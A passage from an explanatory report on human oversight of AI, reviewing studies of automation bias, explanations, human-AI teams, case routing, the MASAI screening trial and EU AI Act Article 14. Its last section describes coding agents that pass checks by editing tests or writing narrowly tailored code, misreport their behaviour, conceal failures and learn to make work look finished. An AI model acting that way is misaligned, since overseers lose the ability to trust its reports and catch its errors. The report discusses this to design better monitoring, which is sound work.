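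Reviewers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who had expressed scepticism in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who viewed AI favourably. They caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. But most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours sceptical reviewers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the extra correct figures that sceptics reject could outweigh the extra errors they catch.

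### Following wrong recommendations

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Wilson and colleagues tested how far it carries a model's racial bias into people's decisions. They asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates within four minutes, and analysed 1,526 decisions. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The first four had résumés of similar quality, and anyone who chose three of them had to take two from one group and one from the other.

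The researchers simulated the recommendations. For the moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, or the reverse of those rates. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often people favoured White candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
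| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| The other group only | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. For low-status jobs, they followed the extremely biased recommendations about 85% of the time. Even people who later called the recommendations poor chose very differently with them than without them.

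Every recommended candidate was qualified, so nobody could have found this bias by checking one decision. It showed only in the totals across many decisions, and a reviewer who sees a few shortlists a week may never see enough of them to notice.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave reviewers an easier task. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In one version the proposed grade was too harsh, because four answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the other it was too lenient, because only one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the other half read that an AI had.

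| Proposed grade | Average distance from fair grade, colleague | Average distance from fair grade, AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label made teachers leave more of the harsh error in place. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the researchers put the increase at 0.30 points, or 22%. The increase was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups were uncertain. Belief in the AI's ability statistically accounted for much of the increase. For the lenient error, the label made no significant difference.

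However, the label explains only a small part of the problem. A grade left at 5 would have been 3 points out. On average, teachers removed only about half of the harsh error and less of the lenient one, regardless of who had supposedly made it, even though they had the right answers marked in front of them.

Medical training doesn't prevent automation bias either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since both groups responded in the same way. The physicians could have worked this out, because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

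In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| Measure | Drug works, "high" label | Drug works, "low" label | Drug useless, "high" label | Drug useless, "low" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
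| Average effectiveness rating (0–100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made the useless drug look effective. A physician who treated 23 of the 30 patients with the "high" label would see about 16 recover. To discover that the drug did nothing, the physician would have to compare them with the seven untreated patients, of whom about five would recover. The recovery rates are the same, but the physician would have three times as many successes to remember among the treated patients. In this experiment, physicians who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective.

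Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could be sensible for doctors who know nothing else about a disease. This is a fair defence of the early decisions, but it doesn't explain the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. The physicians' attitudes towards AI did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug, unlike in Beck and colleagues' study, where attitudes did have an effect.

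### Warnings and a test of implicit bias

A simple response is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reports three experiments with people who were not medical experts. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. The simulated AI was right on five of the six mixtures of cells and always wrong on the other, so it erred in 10 of 60 cases. Many shortcuts also produce errors that are rare overall but systematic in one group.

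After the 60 cases, participants continued without the AI. The table shows their error rates on the mixture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Information given | AI on | AI off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
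| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the only groups that differed significantly were those given the "20% wrong" message and those given no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted cases. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. People who had no AI made far fewer errors than either group that did. Warnings therefore sometimes help, but people can still make most of the extra errors that come with using the AI.

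In the first experiment, the messages did not seem to make people reject more of the AI's correct recommendations. This is encouraging, because wrong overrides can quickly cancel the benefit of review. But people could do this task almost perfectly without help, so they could easily recognise a correct recommendation.

Most participants in the third experiment noticed that the AI made errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed its wrong recommendations. None of the warnings specified which mixture the AI got wrong.

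In the last column, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making its mistakes after it was removed, at four times the rate of people who had never used it. If such reviewers label the next training set, their labels may contain the old model's errors.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening the résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how readily people associate a racial group with high or low status by timing them as they sort words and pictures. Taking it first was associated with about 13% more selections that went against stereotypes, such as choosing Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. However, none of the comparisons between specific conditions was statistically significant, so the result needs further testing. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices.

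### Showing reviewers an explanation

An explanation should let a reviewer see that a model has used a shortcut. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial of this, led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan. The trial gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to identify the cause. Some of the predictions they saw came from an ordinary model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also received heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

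The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in older patients. Clinicians' accuracy barely recovered, even though these heatmaps should have been enough to expose the shortcut. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

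The table compares this trial with two other studies of medical images.

| Task | No AI | AI alone shown | AI with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |

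The 2.2-point difference that heatmaps made with the biased models could easily be due to chance. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that heatmaps brought no significant improvement for neurosurgeons either.

In the first two rows, where clinicians saw no explanations, the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. By a rough calculation, if a model behaved like the biased ones on more than about a fifth of its cases, clinicians would have been more accurate on average without it. Even with a smaller share, the harm would fall mainly on the patients affected by the shortcut, such as those over 80.

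*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists benefited from explanations. The AI system in the study named a visual characteristic that dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from moles and marked where it appeared. This kind of explanation may be easier to check than a heatmap, which shows a location but not what the model found there.

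The improvement of 2.8 points was modest, however, equal to less than half an image for each dermatologist, who judged 16. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 became more accurate, 20 less accurate and 22 did not change. They saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so a second look may account for some of the gain. The study did not use deliberately biased predictions, so it does not show whether such explanations would expose a shortcut.

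Written explanations can help or mislead depending on their format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and three groups received advice from GPT-4, an older language model. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

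| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The list of five diagnoses made radiologists much more likely to accept a wrong first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so people stop looking for others. The finding is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

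It is less certain that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists judge the advice. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 gave its reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the diagnosis alone). An analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

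Together, these studies support using explanations as a modest aid when the model is mostly right. The only study that planted shortcuts found that heatmaps did not protect reviewers. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that people can look at a heatmap and still approve a faulty model.

### When reviewers trust the model too little

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though both could rest on the same evidence.

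A reviewer who doesn't know which features a model relies on can't tell how much its agreement should raise their confidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not, then sees a shadow on the scan that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI also predicts the disease, based on evidence as strong as the shadow. If the AI has detected a different sign, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, but a radiologist who gives the prediction too little weight might raise them only to 8 to 1. If the AI has only detected the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too confident.

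Many experiments on automation bias can't detect whether reviewers distrust a model too much. Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only wrong proposed grades, so a teacher who ignored the proposals would have done best. The labels in Vinas and colleagues' experiment were likewise never useful. Experiments like these measure how many errors reviewers catch, but calculating the net effect of review also requires the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn.

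### People, AI and both together

People who review an AI's output can make fewer errors than the AI alone but more than people working without it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the AI was wrong in 17% of cases. Averaged over all the mixtures of cells, people who used it were wrong in about 6% of cases and people who worked alone in about 3%. Among Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group, including those who used its advice.

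In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that people working with AI usually perform worse than the better of the two alone. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary) better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

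*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, found the same pattern in older and mostly non-generative systems, with differences of 0.64 and −0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more convincing. But results in the 2026 analysis varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of its 1,955 measurements compare the combination with AI alone. AI agents also selected its papers and extracted the data, and people checked only small samples of this work.

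These are averages, and some combinations outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Vicente and Matute cite several studies as evidence that this is possible, including those by Patel and colleagues and Tschandl and colleagues. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways.

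Dividing the work can help. Suppose, for example, that a shortcut misleads the model in 100 of 1,000 cases and the other 900 are ordinary.

| Who decides | Errors in 900 ordinary cases | Errors in 100 unusual cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 18 (2%) | 50 (50%) | 68 |
| Person | 45 (5%) | 10 (10%) | 55 |
| Model for ordinary cases, person for unusual ones | 18 | 10 | 28 |

This division produces half as many errors as the person working alone, without anyone reviewing the model's outputs. It works only if someone can recognise the unusual cases in advance, which requires knowing about the shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for radiology. They recommend giving most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists learn to weigh the AI's predictions correctly.

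### From simulated tasks to real work

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated tasks, where errors are usually more common than in practice. More than half of Beck and colleagues' scored suggestions were wrong, as was every grade in the teachers' experiment. Reviewers may behave differently with a model that errs in 2% of cases, because they would rarely see an error. If they behaved the same way, their overrides of correct outputs would matter far more.

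The participants also had less at stake and less information than real reviewers. A doctor normally has the patient's history and can order another test, while the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had only a label and a recovery. Agarwal and colleagues found that such background information is useful to radiologists, so reviewers may catch more errors in practice than these experiments suggest. But real reviewers also get tired, work under time pressure, and may fear being blamed if they overrule an AI that turns out to be right. Trials in routine care, such as the mammography trial covered in the next section, are better evidence of the overall effect.

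In the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected only a small part of the algorithm's racial disparity.

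## Designing human oversight that can detect shortcuts

Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial disparity in the care-management programme by comparing nearly 50,000 patients. A doctor deciding whether to enrol one patient had no such comparison. Better oversight starts with giving someone a comparison across many patients. It also depends on which cases people check, what they know when they check them, and whether anyone measures how many errors they catch.

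### Why someone has to see the totals

Suppose a hiring tool chooses between pairs of equally qualified candidates, one from group A and one from group B. A reviewer who finds that eight of ten choices favour group A can't conclude much, because a fair process would favour group A at least eight times in about 5% of such samples. If 80 of 100 choices favour group A, chance is no longer a realistic explanation, because a fair process would favour group A at least 80 times in less than one in a billion such samples.

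Detecting weaker biases, such as the 74% preference for White candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, takes more cases. With a bias of that size, the favoured group would get at least eight of ten choices only about half of the time. In 100 choices, it would almost always get at least 60, a result that a fair process produces about 3% of the time.

Visible errors can also be spread too thinly across reviewers for any one of them to see the pattern. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 50 scans a week with a model's help. One scan in 50 comes from a new scanner, and the model misreads half of those. Each radiologist sees about one such scan a week and one error every two weeks, which looks like random error. If they all record their corrections, a weekly table of errors by scanner will show 10 errors in 20 scans.

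*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone such as a radiologist corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone such as a developer tracks results over many cases and can retrain the model or change how people use it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces laws and contracts. The paper gives monitoring fairness between groups as an example of longer-term work on aggregate data.

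The person who sees the totals needs a record of each case's group, as in an audit of training data. Lopsided totals are only a reason to investigate, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision. Someone who checks 20 attributes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get one false alarm on average. A pattern that recurs in new cases is much more convincing than one seen only once.

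### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer's opinion is more useful if it is independent of the model's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers can avoid this by recording their answer before looking at the model's.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. Cases with an AI risk score above a set limit went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had not selected them. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found at least about as many cancers as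 two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The study compared combinations of readers, so it doesn't show how much hiding the AI's result contributed.

An independent judgement takes as long as doing the case without AI, so a team that adopted the model to save time will probably reserve such judgements for a random sample and for cases where an error would do serious harm.

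### Sending only some cases to people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a rule for deciding which cases need a person. It applies to yes-or-no questions where the AI gives a probability, x, that the answer is yes. The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases that the AI rates at 70%. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the share of cases that people get right after seeing x. The rule is to

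automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and otherwise ask a person.

In the first stage of a fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without internet access. When GPT-4o gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than GPT-4o only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and outside that range they would have done better by copying its answer.

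In the second stage, new participants tried several arrangements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without its probabilities otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with its probabilities otherwise | 74.9% |

When people had to decide every case, the AI's probabilities improved their accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Once the AI handled the cases where it was confident, showing people its probabilities for the rest made no significant difference. Showing only three levels of probability worked as well as showing the exact figures when people decided every case (72.5% accuracy).

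The participants lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. By contrast, the radiologists in the 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues mainly gave the AI too little weight. Training that helps one group of reviewers may therefore not help another.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with a much better model by keeping the first-stage results for people and replacing GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time, while people who saw its probabilities would be right 83.0% of the time. The best division would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone. Sol's true accuracy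 is probably higher, because 12 of 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

A shortcut can defeat a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person, because it can make a model confident where it is wrong. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of 1,000 diagnoses and 950 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If all 50 errors fall among 100 scans from a new scanner, the model is right only half the time on those scans, yet the rule sends none of them to a person.

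Showing people the model's confidence might not help either, because they may look less carefully when it is high. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave 50%.

A team can reduce the risk by checking calibration separately for each scanner, clinic or patient group. To catch shortcuts that nobody suspects, the team should still send a random sample of automated cases to human reviewers. A sample of 200 of the 1,000 diagnoses would include about 20 scans from the new scanner and ten errors.

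### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women in routine breast screening to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The radiologists also had the AI's results to support their decisions.

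Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*. The table combines them with the trial's earlier findings.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
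| Reading workload | Standard | 44% lower |

The second row includes both cancers found at screening and those diagnosed before the next screening (interval cancers). The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the detection rate to about 78% even if interval cancers had not changed. Finding more cancers is useful only if they would have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

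The trial tested the whole arrangement in routine care, so it can't separate the effect of giving high-risk mammograms a second reader from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's results. It also did not test whether the radiologists would notice a shortcut.

If a shortcut lowered some women's scores, their mammograms would have one reader instead of two. *Performance across different versions* examined this software's scores in past screening data. The version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but barely changed the second. A screening programme that allocates readers by score should therefore track interval cancers by score, scanner and patient group.

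### Giving reviewers information the model lacks

A reviewer who sees the same X-ray as the model also sees the hospital mark and may be influenced by it too. The patient's history or a second test is more useful because the mark can't affect it. In the fact-checking study, people could search the web but GPT-4o could not, which may explain part of the people's advantage on uncertain statements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated benefit of involving people was about 0.7 points when Sol had no web access and less than 0.5 when it did.

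Reviewers also need information relevant to the suspected shortcut. If a model might be using the scanner to predict pneumonia, the reviewer needs to know which scanner took the image and whether the patient has symptoms. A reviewer who knows only that the patient came from a ward with many pneumonia cases could repeat the model's mistake.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them some. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, propose studies in which reviewers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. A version for everyday work could have four steps:

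1. Collect cases with known answers, and attach wrong outputs to some of them and correct outputs to the others.
2. Mix these cases into the reviewers' normal work.
3. Record how many wrong outputs the reviewers correct and how many correct ones they overturn.
4. Remove the planted cases before they can affect anyone.

The third step gives the two rates needed to calculate whether review reduces errors overall. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

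The planted errors should resemble the ones a shortcut would cause. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study were much better at catching swapped digits than errors that required specialist knowledge, so a test with only simple errors would greatly overstate reviewers' ability. If a model may rely on a hospital's mark, the team could plant X-rays of healthy patients that show the mark and are paired with a false diagnosis of pneumonia.

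The people who monitor totals need a different test. A team could give them a month of simulated hiring decisions, 74% of which favour one group, then see whether anyone notices the imbalance and how long it takes.

Langer and colleagues report no results for their proposals, so it isn't yet clear how well such tests predict performance on real errors. Reviewers who know about the test may also become more careful while it lasts. Langer and colleagues note that the tests take expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. It would be sensible to repeat them when the model or staff changes.

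### Time, authority and skill

Reviewers can't do much if they have only seconds for each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on places where they thought the AI tended to award points wrongly. Reviewers can use the AI's error patterns to find shortcuts only if they know the model's weaknesses, so they need its test results.

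Reviewers also need the authority to have the model changed. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A reviewer who can correct a single diagnosis but can't get the model retrained will have to keep correcting the same error.

Reviewers can become discouraged when they can't see the results of their work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetitive work and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors created a sense of community, but neither removed this doubt. The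 lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and used it to update the assistant only once. The study was small, but it suggests that telling reviewers what happened after they reported a problem would be an easy improvement.

Reviewers' skills can also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and setting aside work that maintains their expertise, but they don't test these remedies in their position paper. Having reviewers handle some cases without AI could help maintain their skills, and would also show how accurate they are on their own.

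### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

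- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

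These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

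One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

Article 14 could support oversight that detects shortcuts, since monitoring for unexpected performance can include checking totals by group, but it doesn't explicitly require such checks. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

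### False assurance or a demand for evidence

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that these policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or proposed laws, and concluded that they rely on checks that most research suggests people can't reliably perform. The policies may make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

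The care-management programme fits this description well, because the hospital could have said that its doctors had the final say even though most of the disparity remained.

Green criticises human review of individual decisions. The criticism applies less to people who study aggregate results, run tests or withdraw a system, and Green wants more of this institutional oversight. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human checks work. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

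Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the law could require the same evidence. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and a regulator could interpret this as a measured detection rate. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, which might cover whether reviewers are trained and whether there is a stop button, or run an empirical test of whether reviewers catch errors. Checklists are cheaper, but an organisation could pass one with reviewers who miss most errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring a test when the checklist result is unclear.

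The reply is convincing only if failing a test has consequences. If reviewers catch 30% of planted errors and the organisation changes nothing, the test becomes another source of false assurance. Much therefore depends on the standards, which are unfinished. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

### Overseeing software agents

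AI agents make review harder because they carry out many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. If an agent asked for approval 300 times a day and each careful check took two minutes, checking everything would take ten hours. Mitchell and colleagues call the usual result approval fatigue, in which users keep approving requests without paying close attention. To judge one step properly, a user may also have to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it has chosen, all of which can change quickly.

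Users then adopt shortcuts of their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Passing the tests is only a proxy for correctness, because an agent could pass them by changing the tests or by writing code that handles only the tested cases. A developer who checks only the test results would approve that code.

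Faas, Dargasz and colleagues draw on a classification that groups oversight by when it happens, which suggests a way to divide the work. Before the agent starts, people can limit the files, accounts and tools it may use. While it runs, they can limit approval checks to actions that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment. If ten of the 300 daily requests involve such actions, checking them carefully takes 20 minutes a day. Afterwards, reviewers can examine a sample of the logs.

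Logs also let reviewers look for patterns across tasks. One edited test file may be a legitimate correction, but if an agent edits the tests in 40 of 100 tasks where its first attempt failed, and in 2 of 100 where it succeeded, reviewers should find out why. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour and conceal failures, so the logs need to record the agent's actions directly.

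Careless approvals could also affect later models. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' responses, so weak oversight becomes part of the training data. If tired users approve whatever looks finished, an agent can learn to make work look finished, much as a reward model learns to favour long or confident answers. Planted errors would help too, because developers could leave out approvals from periods when users missed most of those errors.
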